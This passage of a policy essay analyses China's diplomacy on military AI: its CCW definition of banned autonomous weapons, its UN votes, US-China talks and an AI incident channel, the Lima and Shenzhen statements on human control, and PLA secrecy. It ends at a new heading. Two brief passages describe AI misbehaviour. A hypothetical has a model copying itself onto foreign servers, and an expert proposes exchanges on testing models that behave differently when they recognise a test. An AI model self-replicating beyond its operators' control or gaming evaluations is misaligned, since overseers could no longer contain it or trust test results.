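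The declaration consists of ten measures of responsible behaviour. According to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, its endorsers agreed that armed forces should use AI within a responsible human chain of command and minimise unintended bias and accidents. The measures cover all military AI, including systems that are not weapons.

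China has not endorsed the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), which also does not list Russia, India or Pakistan as endorsers. Singapore, Morocco, Malawi and Libya did endorse it, so support was not limited to American allies. In March 2024 the State Department held a first meeting of endorsing states, with 161 participants from 60 countries, according to *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump. The endorsers, by then 54, planned three working groups.

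China's absence from the American initiative is weaker evidence about its attitude to military AI than its refusal in Seoul. Few governments would expect China to join a US-led effort on the conduct of armies while the two countries were competing over chips and Taiwan. The REAIM hosts tried to prevent any single country from dominating their summits, and the host of the first summit had obtained China's endorsement.

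### China's own papers on military AI

China had proposed its own principles before either initiative existed. On 13 December 2021 Li Song, then China's disarmament ambassador, presented a position paper on the military uses of AI at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the UN expert group meets. According to Xinhua (2021), he described it as China's first proposal for regulating these uses and the first of its kind under the Convention. The paper covers research, deployment and use, a wider scope than the autonomous weapons the expert group usually discusses.

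China wants all countries to comply with humanitarian law, which protects civilians and limits methods of warfare, and to observe ethical norms when they develop AI weapons. SCMP's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare* reported that Li also said China opposed using AI "to seek absolute military superiority" or to undermine other countries' sovereignty. It would be hard to test whether an army was complying with that, since every army seeks an advantage and the paper's critics could fairly ask at what point an advantage becomes absolute. But the phrase shows that Chinese diplomats regard military AI as a question about the balance of power between states as well as the safety of particular systems.

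In November 2025 China restated its position in a paper to the Convention's annual meeting. China (2025) wrote that the military use of AI should help to maintain peace, comply with international law and minimise civilian casualties, and that states should balance humanitarian concerns against legitimate security needs. It called the Convention the "most appropriate forum" for discussing autonomous weapons. The paper does not mention human control, but this omission means little. Most of the paper is about landmines and the Convention's general work, and Chinese delegates regularly raise human control in the expert group. A government white paper on arms control from the same month lists AI, outer space and cyberspace among the newer fields that need international security rules.

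These papers set out principles for all states, and in this respect resemble the Call to Action more than the Pathways. None of them describes what the PLA has built, how it tests its systems or who approves their use.

### The weapons China would ban

China has been most specific in the UN expert group on autonomous weapons. The group works by consensus, so any state can block a decision. *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* to an earlier review conference, in 2016, pointed out that states had no agreed definition of these weapons. China still supported a binding protocol on their use, modelled on the protocol on blinding lasers.

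By April 2018, China's next paper to the group no longer included that support. Days later, its delegation called for a ban on using fully autonomous weapons that would leave states free to develop them. Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, saw "strategic ambiguity" in this sequence of events and a wish to keep options open.

A ban on use alone would let an army design, test and store autonomous weapons, and its rivals would have to rely on its promise not to launch them. A ban on development would stop the work earlier, but inspectors would find it very hard to check, because the software that lets a drone find a vehicle can also let it find a lost hiker. China's chosen model, the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, is closer to a ban on use. It forbids states to use or transfer the lasers, but not to develop or make them.

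#### Five traits

In August 2022 Chinese diplomats proposed a definition. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) divides the weapons into "unacceptable" systems, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. The unacceptable systems have five basic characteristics:

| Characteristic | Meaning in the working paper |
|---|---|
| Lethality | The system carries a payload sufficient to kill |
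| Autonomy | No human intervenes or has control at any point in the task |
| No termination | Once the system starts, nobody can stop it |
| Indiscriminate killing | The system kills and maims regardless of conditions and targets |
| Evolution | The system learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond human expectations |

China's diplomats wrote that a legal instrument like the laser protocol could cover weapons with all five characteristics. An acceptable system may be highly autonomous, but it must always be under human control, and people must be able to suspend it at any time. Each country would decide how to regulate acceptable systems. For research and development, the paper recommends "self-restraint".

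Suppose an army builds a drone that patrols a front line for hours, recognises tanks and attacks them. It is lethal, and no human takes part once it is in the air. But its operators can call it back, it attacks tanks but not tractors, and its software does not change in flight. It lacks three of the five characteristics, so the proposed ban would not cover it.

If enemy jamming cuts the drone's radio link and nobody can recall it, the drone still falls outside the ban because it does not kill indiscriminately or evolve. But it does not meet the paper's conditions for an acceptable system either, because people cannot suspend it. Many of the hard cases in a war with heavy jamming would fall between these two categories.

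In the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), Gerald Mako, a researcher affiliated with the University of Cambridge, calls the threshold "remarkably narrow". He argues that it excludes a wide range of weapons, including many that China is developing, and that China's idea of human control is closer to supervising a system than to approving each attack. He adds that China publishes very little about how it reviews the legality of new weapons, and that other major powers are similarly secretive.

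Chinese delegates disagree that the definition is narrow. Those interviewed for *China's position on autonomous weapons* expected rapid progress to produce weapons with no human oversight soon, especially in advanced countries such as the United States. If they are right, the proposed ban would cover real weapons before long. But an army could still avoid the ban by fitting a weapon with a reliable off switch, whatever else the weapon did. Even that may be useful, since an off switch is one of the simplest safeguards against a machine that behaves in ways its makers did not intend.

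China supports negotiating a binding treaty, but only "when conditions are ripe", as its delegation put it in 2024. Mako takes this to mean after states agree on definitions and scope. China repeated this condition at the General Assembly in October 2025. Many other governments want to move sooner. In September 2025, 39 states urged immediate negotiations in the expert group. In November, Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) wrote a working paper on the group's progress on behalf of 44 states, which included France, Germany and Pakistan but not China.

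### Votes in the General Assembly

No single government can block a General Assembly resolution, and each must take a public position in a recorded vote. The United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023) reported that the Assembly's disarmament committee approved the first resolution on autonomous weapons on 1 November 2023. China abstained. Podar's *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* (2024) reports that the full Assembly adopted the text that December with 152 votes in favour, and the next resolution a year later with 166.

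Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, reports in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) that the 2024 resolution also provided for talks in New York open to all states, including those that have not joined the Convention. This extended the discussion beyond Geneva, where consensus gives each party a veto. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin note in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that the Assembly also received the Secretary-General's first report on military AI in 2025.

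On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted on three resolutions on military AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* gives the results, so the major powers' votes can be compared directly.

| Subject of the resolution | For | Against | Abstentions | China | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI in general | 167 | 5 | 5 | For | Against | Against |
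| AI in nuclear command systems | 118 | 9 | 44 | Abstained | Against | Against |
| Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 | Abstained | Against | Against |

The United States voted for the UN General Assembly's first resolution on military AI in general in 2024 but opposed the 2025 one, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The 2025 resolution set up informal exchanges in Geneva, including a three-day meeting in 2026, where states could discuss the Secretary-General's report. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) says it would then write a factual summary. China's vote for more discussion commits it to very little, but it shows that China accepts the UN as a place to discuss military AI beyond autonomous weapons.

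The Assembly went further in the nuclear resolution, demanding that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. Six nuclear-armed states voted against it: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The other three, China, India and Pakistan, abstained, according to RSIS (2026), a Singaporean school of international studies. A year earlier, Britain and France had endorsed the Blueprint, which called for human control over nuclear decisions. Their votes suggest that a government can accept that principle and still oppose Assembly demands about its nuclear forces, so China's abstention does not show that it would let a machine make nuclear decisions.

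China abstained on the resolution on autonomous weapons, as did Argentina, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. The resolution urged the Convention's parties to finish their draft elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations". The Chinese government supports the expert group and says it wants a treaty eventually, but holds that negotiations should wait for agreement on definitions. Its abstention is consistent with that position. Abstaining also lets China avoid siding with either the large majority or the states that oppose the resolution outright.

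Support for the annual resolution has held steady. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 countries voted for the latest one on 29 October 2026. By then diplomats were preparing for the Convention's review conference in Geneva in mid-November. Elmer Schialer, Peru's ambassador, had proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years, with a draft treaty text by 2028. A group of seven countries wanted 25 days and a draft in 2027.

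CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the conference agreed to further talks but left open whether any future measures would be binding, and attributed the weak result to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. Because the Convention's parties decide by consensus, China can still block any text that would ban more weapons than its five-part definition covers.

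## What China and the United States have agreed about AI

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, two weeks after China signed the Bletchley Declaration. The White House reported that both leaders wanted their governments to hold talks on the risks of advanced AI, and the Chinese government also listed an AI dialogue among the results. Biden and Xi also agreed to restore high-level contacts between their armed forces, which China had cut off in August 2022 after the US House Speaker visited Taiwan. Both governments presented the AI talks and the military contacts as separate results, and they have mostly kept the two separate since.

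### The Geneva session, May 2024

The only session under Biden took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American side with Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the National Security Council. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led a team mainly from civilian bodies, including the Ministry of Science and Technology. Neither country's defence ministry had a leading role.

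The two governments issued separate summaries of the talks, and both described an exchange on how each country sees and manages the risks of AI. The Americans also raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry and argued that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. American officials had said beforehand that their technology controls were not open to negotiation.

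In August 2024 Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, visited Beijing, and the Chinese account of his talks with Foreign Minister Wang Yi mentioned a second AI session "at an appropriate time". No second session followed, and neither government seems to have explained why in public. Much of the reason is timing, since Biden left office in January 2025 and Donald Trump then escalated a trade war with China. But Biden's officials had eight months after the first session, in Geneva, to meet again. The dispute over chips probably made a second round less attractive to Beijing, though no official has confirmed that.

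### The Lima statement on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese government said the same in almost identical words. Both governments also said the leaders had stressed the need to develop military AI in a prudent and responsible manner. China had used those two adjectives about military AI in its Global AI Governance Initiative a year earlier, so on this point Beijing agreed to little that it had not already written.

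The Lima statement's sentence on nuclear weapons does not mention AI and covers only the decision to use a weapon. A general could use a model to rank the targets, estimate the enemy's losses and recommend a time to strike without contradicting the statement, so long as a person made the choice. The leaders did not provide for inspections or agree how either country would show that it was complying. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, according to AI Safety in China. If he is right, the two governments will eventually have to discuss the uses of AI that the statement leaves out.

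AI Safety in China credits the Geneva session with producing the statement. That is plausible, since officials may have done preparatory work there, but neither government mentioned nuclear weapons in its summary of the session. Washington was also publicly pressing for a commitment that only people would decide to use nuclear weapons. Twelve days before Geneva, Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, urged China and Russia to match the American, British and French commitments to this.

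The Lima agreement remains the clearest between the two countries on AI and weapons, because both published it and their versions match. However, neither government voted for the stronger text on nuclear command systems that the UN General Assembly adopted in December 2025.

### Talks resume in 2026

After Trump's visit to China from 13 to 15 May 2026, China's Foreign Ministry announced that the two presidents had held a "constructive exchange" on AI and agreed on an intergovernmental dialogue, but it gave no agenda. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue was meant to stop powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors", such as criminals or terrorists. Neither government wants such groups to have these models, and an agreement to keep the models from them would not limit either country's military. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had sounded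 open to a wider agenda, urging both countries to "check brakes before setting off".

Bessent expected AI talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about eighteen to begin. The teams of He Lifeng and Bessent discussed AI in New York on 20 September, during the eighth round of trade consultations, alongside tariff cuts and new councils on trade and investment. Four days later, according to Global Times, China's Commerce Ministry reported consensus on the trade questions, but on AI it reported only a first dialogue under the trade mechanism. The two countries had already held AI talks in Geneva, outside that mechanism.

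The session was probably too short to settle much. A person involved on the Chinese side said that time had been very tight and that the two countries planned to discuss specific questions in November, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account with ties to China's state broadcaster.

He Lifeng and Bessent are trade negotiators, so they could link AI to chips and tariffs, the subjects on which each government most wants concessions, but neither runs a technical agency that tests models.

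### The dialogue and the incident channel

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Afterwards the two governments announced a permanent AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The texts, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes one after the other, are close but not identical:

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
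|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral channel for SI incidents | A bilateral channel for AI incidents |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the American name does not limit the talks to machines far cleverer than people. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, according to the Axios report *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese text kept "AI". This small disagreement shows that one government's report of a shared position can go further than the other's.

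In New York, Bessent had concentrated on the incident channel, which some commentators compared to the Cold War "red telephone" between Moscow and Washington. That hotline had a clearer purpose, which was to prevent nuclear war. Berkowitz noted that it was not clear which AI incidents would justify using the new channel or what each side would tell the other. By 17 November the governments had still not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

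Suppose a laboratory in Hangzhou discovers that one of its models has copied itself on to rented servers in Virginia. The laboratory would first have to tell a Chinese regulator, which might prefer to keep the incident quiet. Someone would have to judge whether a copy that had done no damage was serious enough to report. An official in Beijing would then need the name of an American who could get the servers switched off, and the American would need enough technical detail to find the right machines without receiving the model's secrets. Each step could take anywhere from an hour to a week, and a week would probably be too long.

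玉渊谭天 raised several of these questions in its list of topics for November. It wanted the two countries to agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour amounts to a severe loss of control. It also wanted them to agree on which incidents they must report, how quickly and with what information, and what should follow when one side fails to report. Consequences for failing to report would be the hardest part for either government to accept, since they would oblige it to use the telephone line.

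American specialists had more modest hopes. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, proposed starting with "selective sharing" of limited information, including discussion of already public incidents, at a Brookings event on 6 October, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested technical exchanges on how to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Both men hoped that in November the talks would become a regular process and produce some way to communicate about cross-border incidents. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a model for now. He cited the lack of data needed for such negotiations and the two countries' different views of the risks.

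### The promise on military communications

The military agreement from the state visit was separate from the leaders' list of outcomes. Xinhua listed eight outcomes on which Xi and Trump had reached consensus, including the AI dialogue and the incident channel. "In addition to the eight outcomes", it reported, the two militaries had agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) carries the list.

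The announcement does not connect the memorandum to AI. Crisis communication between militaries usually concerns ships, aircraft and missiles, where a misread manoeuvre can start a fight. Such communication would also be useful if an AI system caused an incident, for example if a drone strayed or a warning program raised a false alarm, but the two militaries could discuss the incident without revealing how they use AI.

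| Arrangement | Who is responsible | What was public by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Bessent and He Lifeng led the September session | Next exchange due in November; no session announced |
| AI incident channel | Bessent pursued it for the US; no staff named | Agreed in principle; no public threshold for an alert |
| Military crisis communications | The two armed forces; no officials named | Memorandum promised; no signing date given |

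*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, observed that the statement from China's Foreign Ministry gave few details. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management as an attempt to make stable relations depend less on the two leaders. That attempt had produced two names and a date for AI by the end of the visit.

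### Two accounts of the Shenzhen meeting

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said that in the next stage he wanted the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen to advance the dialogue. In the quoted remarks he did not connect human judgement with the armed forces.

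Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour, according to the Straits Times report *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Their other topics included trade, Taiwan, Iran and narcotics, and interpretation must have taken some of the time. They can have spent only a few minutes on AI unless officials had settled a text in advance, and neither government has published one.

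Bessent gave the American account on television the next day. He described the understanding in three ways in the course of the interview, which AsiaOne quotes, and they do not mean the same thing:

- humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes"
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions"
- no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

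The first version would change how both navies fight. Warships of both countries carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because no sailor could react in time. If a person had to take part in every decision to fire, the guns would be useless against those missiles. The third version would change almost nothing, since officers already order major operations and neither country has proposed letting a machine start one. An admiral could approve an operation, let autonomous drones choose their targets for hours afterward, and still comply. The effect of the second version depends on what counts as a major action, which Bessent did not define.

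The Chinese account, which Xinhua published on the day of the meeting, covers a broader subject but presents human control of AI as Xi's proposal, not a joint decision. Xi said that the two countries "should strengthen communication and coordination" against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Chinese officials choose such verbs with care, and elsewhere in the same report Xinhua wrote that "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for the relationship.

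#### Which account is more reliable

These facts have several possible explanations. Bessent may have turned a general remark into a military commitment, which was a better achievement to announce at home. Chinese officials may have left out a military point that Xi did accept, perhaps because they did not want foreigners to hold the PLA to it. Or each side may have heard what it expected. Xi's phrase has no exception for armed forces, so an American listener could reasonably take "always" to include them.

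The Lima statement helps to choose between these readings. In Lima the leaders agreed on a sentence about a military subject and both governments published it, so Beijing was willing, at least in 2024, to endorse a narrow limit on weapons. If Trump and Xi had agreed on a similar sentence in Shenzhen, the Chinese government would have had a precedent for publishing it. Xi had also spoken of human control in Washington two months earlier, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), so it was not new for him to use the phrase again.

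Most likely, the presidents agreed on a general principle and Bessent described its military meaning in his own words. His description may accurately reflect Trump's understanding. But a television interview with a foreign finance minister is not enough evidence that the PLA has made a commitment. The American side has also not shown that the Pentagon has accepted any new limit.

Udinmwen (2026) reported in the TechRadar article *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that by 28 November neither side had explained how the understanding would work. As of 5 December, the White House appears not to have published a fact sheet containing the military point, and China appears not to have commented on Bessent's claim. China's silence could mean tacit acceptance, but Beijing could equally have seen no benefit in contradicting a friendly remark a few weeks before the next summit.

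### The November session and the Miami summit

The dialogue's next session was due in November, but as of 5 December neither government appears to have announced that it took place. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri (2026) still described it as planned for that month in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article for the Chinese news outlet Caixin. Abiri called the incident channel a good first step but pointed out that it is used only after something has gone wrong. He wanted the governments to next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

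Officials may have met without saying so, or may count the Shenzhen summit as the exchange they had promised, but a delay seems at least as likely. China's Commerce Ministry did announce that another new body, the Board of Trade, had held its first meeting by video on 13 November. Chip controls were again a source of friction. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power. In Geneva, Chinese officials had complained mainly about this kind of restriction.

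Pre-release testing, which Bessent proposed, could also be difficult for Beijing. In May, before the talks began, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University welcomed mutual exchange on how to evaluate models but warned that China would not accept "being folded passively" into compliance frameworks that the United States had defined alone. Her view is not official policy, but she identifies a likely obstacle. The American companies and institutes that test models have published more of their methods than their Chinese counterparts, so a shared method could easily be an American one.

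Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. As of 5 December, the summit had not taken place, so there was no result on AI to report. Trade will probably take up much of the meeting, because the two governments still have to complete tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports in each direction and their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

### The dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua

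Scholars and former officials have discussed military AI more openly than the governments have. Brookings and CISS, the Tsinghua centre where Sun works, began an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security in October 2019, four years before the Woodside meeting. Retired officers and diplomats from both countries have taken part. Because they cannot commit their governments, they can discuss, without appearing to concede anything, how a weapon might fail or which targets it should never attack.

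In December 2020 two of its leaders, Fu Ying and John Allen, set out their ideas together in the magazine *Noema*. Fu, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, founded the Tsinghua centre, and Allen, a retired US Marine Corps general, was then president of Brookings. They argued that the two countries should start work on limits for AI-enabled weapons before such weapons became common, and should consider which targets to put off limits and how to maintain human oversight. In 2024 the two institutions published a joint glossary of AI terms. The glossary matters because Chinese diplomats have spent years telling the UN expert group that negotiations on autonomous weapons must wait for agreed definitions.

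CISS scholars have since proposed further steps in their own names. In May 2026 Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, called a sweeping framework between the two countries "unrealistic" and recommended narrow projects where both face the same risk. She warned that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. Her proposals included exchanges on testing, shared terminology, joint exercises simulating an AI crisis, and a way to communicate about incidents. The governments have since agreed to the last of these but have not put it into practice.

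Sun wanted China and the United States to turn the Lima statement into detailed procedures for assessing and controlling risk, and to persuade other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia, to accept it. An opportunity came in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi held a summit with Vladimir Putin on the same day as their own meeting. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), the three leaders declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable. Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026) lists UN reform, energy security, the International Criminal Court and nuclear risk reduction as subjects, but not AI.

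## The explanation from military secrecy and bargaining

In 2022 Gregory Allen disclosed that the Pentagon had twice asked China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) to discuss the risks of military AI, and that the PLA had refused both times. Allen, a former director of strategy and policy at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Pentagon's AI office at the time, described the refusals in *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington. His account is the natural starting point for the view that the PLA and the Party leadership expect to lose more than they would gain by discussing military AI with foreigners.

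The Pentagon asked through formal channels for a dialogue between the two militaries on reducing the risks of AI, but the PLA would not allow the subject on the agenda. Allen's example of a risk is a Chinese early-warning system that wrongly reports an American surprise attack, leading China to start a war with what it believes is a counterattack. Allen did not date the requests or name the meetings, and he noted that the US government had never publicly acknowledged them. The account therefore depends on one well-placed American witness, and nobody on the Chinese side has explained the refusals.

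Allen's own explanation is mostly about incentives. The United States already published a good deal about how it tests and governs military AI, so China could learn this without offering anything in return. Chinese officials were also already winning praise abroad for calling for dialogue, so real talks would have brought drawbacks and little further benefit. He thought the Foreign Ministry's statements at the UN were no substitute for such talks, because the ministry cannot speak with authority for the PLA.

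Later testimony suggests that the PLA's reticence extends well beyond AI. In December 2024 Ely Ratner, then the Pentagon's senior official for the region, said the PLA had answered questions about its modernisation with an "explicit refusal", according to Defense One (2024). He described the same problem in space and cyber. This supports the explanation from secrecy, but it also means that the PLA may treat AI like any other new capability it would rather not discuss.

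### What an honest answer would give away

In 2020 Xi described the PLA's modernisation in three stages. Mechanisation supplies modern weapons, "informatization" collects and connects their data, and "intelligentization" uses AI to manage the data, automate weapons and speed up decisions. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), written for RAND, an American research organisation, reviewed more than 100 articles published in PLA-linked journals and newspapers between January 2024 and July 2025. Most of the research concerned weapons and the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. PLA Daily, the army's official newspaper, ran one or two articles a month on the subject.

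American officials also place AI near the centre of Chinese war planning. According to the Department of Defense's latest annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), the PLA's core operational concept is "Multi-Domain Precision Warfare", in which commanders would use AI and large amounts of data to find weak points in the American military system and strike them quickly. Stokes (2024) said in congressional testimony, *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, that Beijing considers this modernisation necessary to keep pace with changes in warfare.

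Even a modest conversation about safety would touch on these plans. For example, American officers might ask how the PLA tests software that detects submarines. Chinese researchers have written that underwater sensors are limited and that few datasets exist, so an honest answer would show the Americans where their submarines could hide. A vague assurance that testing is thorough would be useless to them.

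If it were more open, the PLA might also have to reveal its suppliers. Under a policy called military-civil fusion, the government encourages companies and universities to pass technology to the armed forces, and the Pentagon reports that the PLA uses conferences, research funds and state laboratories to keep civilian AI experts working on military projects. Some of the technology is American. The Jamestown Foundation, a research group in Washington, described how Chinese defence researchers had adapted Llama, an open model from Meta. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reported that others had used models from OpenAI and Anthropic. If the PLA explained candidly how it trained a system, a Chinese company could lose its access to American chips, or an American laboratory could close an account.

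If Chinese leaders reason this way, openness on civilian AI and silence on military AI serve the same purpose. Civilian diplomacy helps China keep its access to chips, foreign research and markets, which frank talk about military uses would put at risk. At the Geneva session in May 2024, Chinese officials objected to American technology limits and proposed joint research projects, according to China-US Focus, a website on US-China relations. That fits the argument, but no Chinese official has cited protecting access to suppliers as a reason for avoiding military talks.

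### What Chinese officers already publish

PLA authors write quite freely about the faults of AI, which counts against an explanation based on secrecy. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, reviewed more than 370 articles in PLA Daily and found high hopes for AI alongside open discussion of malfunctions, biased data, ethical dilemmas and manipulation by an enemy.

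The articles that Wang and colleagues studied are more detailed. They warn that models may invent information, or that an enemy may feed the models fake signals, maps and videos. They also warn of "information cocoons", in which officers see only the explanations that their AI system favours. Some warn that AI will make mistakes no human would make, which users will miss because they are hard to imagine. Others warn of back doors in software and attacks on the power plants and computing centres that AI needs. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College argues that because a model cannot take responsibility for its actions, armies need clear rules on which people are responsible.

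Chinese defence experts have also criticised the PLA's own practices. In 2024 CSET, a security and technology research centre at Georgetown University, reported that experts whose work it had examined were worried about weak military standards and inadequate testing. Many were concerned that using untrustworthy AI in war could kill civilians, hit friendly forces or escalate a conflict.

These publications show that ignorance of the dangers is not why the PLA avoids talks. The problems they describe would even make a reasonable agenda for talks. But most of these faults could affect any army's AI, and an American planner could not learn from the publications which Chinese system fails, or how badly. Wang and colleagues found only conceptual discussion of AI that speeds up command decisions or coordinates groups of machines, and no evidence of working applications. Researchers publish on problems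 such as unreliable data so that colleagues will fix them, but a general who described the same problems to the Pentagon would be confirming them to the PLA's main rival.

Procurement documents have similar limits. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA issued in 2023 and 2024, covering command, intelligence, surveillance and targeting. The requests were public, so the PLA's secrecy is far from complete. But they show what the PLA wanted, and sometimes what it lacked, without showing whether the products worked.

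Wang and colleagues found little in the PLA articles on escalation, loss of control over AI or the spread of weapons of mass destruction, which are among the subjects that most concern American specialists. They could not tell whether PLA researchers lack interest in these subjects, leave them to civilian experts or discuss them only in classified journals. Only the last possibility would support the explanation from secrecy. The sample was also imperfect, since Wang's team sometimes had only an article's abstract.

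When PLA officers do raise these dangers publicly, they often attribute them to the United States. Shi Haiming and two co-authors at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology warned that a "hegemonic country" with autonomous weapons would intervene abroad more readily. The South China Morning Post reported that at a 2024 security conference in Singapore, a senior PLA officer who would not be named criticised how fast the United States was putting AI into weapons and asked what would happen if it did the same in nuclear systems. In March 2026 Beijing warned that excessive American military use of AI could lead to a "Terminator-like" future, according to Dawn's *China sounds alarm over US military use of AI* (2026). The PLA can make such statements about American systems without inviting questions about its own.

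### Whether rules would slow the PLA

Chinese military writers hope AI will let the PLA overtake richer armed forces. Fu Wanjuan, a professor at the National University of Defense Technology, wrote in 2025 of creating a "new generational gap" with the forces of developed countries. International testing norms could delay this. The Pentagon has spent years on testing guidance and ethical principles for AI, according to Allen's commentary, while the experts in CSET's study considered the PLA's testing too weak. A shared standard would therefore probably require more new work from the PLA than from the Americans.

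Rules on human control might also be inconvenient because the PLA doubts its officers' abilities. It has long complained of the "five incapables", a list of things its officers struggle to do, including judging a situation and making operational decisions by themselves. Wang and colleagues suggest that the PLA may use advanced AI to make up for these shortcomings. If so, it would find it hard to promise that its commanders will always understand and question the AI's advice.

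Politics could increase the temptation to rely on AI. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Nouwens, 2025) suggests that if corruption persists among senior officers, the leadership could turn to AI-assisted command as protection against disloyal ones. The authorities have already acted against senior officers, removing Li Shangfu as defence minister in October 2023 and suspending Admiral Miao Hua, who ran the Central Military Commission's political work, in November 2024. But Nouwens raises the idea only as a possibility. She describes AI-assisted command as a distant prospect and lists political risk among the obstacles to it.

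A serious weakness of the argument about rules is that a country trying to catch up can also gain from limits on the leader. He Lei, a retired lieutenant general and former deputy director of the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, called for UN restrictions on AI in warfare, according to the Jamestown Foundation. A rule on autonomous weapons would also constrain Washington more now than it would have in 2022. By March 2026 the Trump administration was seeking unconditional military use of AI companies' models, and the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to let its Claude model be used for mass surveillance and autonomous lethal warfare, Dawn reported.

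China has also accepted general norms like these before. In 2019 it agreed to guidelines on autonomous weapons with the United States and 96 other countries, according to Lau's 2023 South China Morning Post article, *China, US see the risks AI systems can bring*. Under the guidelines, humans must remain responsible for such weapons and armies should test them fully before use. The guidelines were not binding and did not require countries to share test results. Beijing may therefore fear inspection or detailed questions, but there is little sign that it fears the principles.

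### Military contacts as leverage

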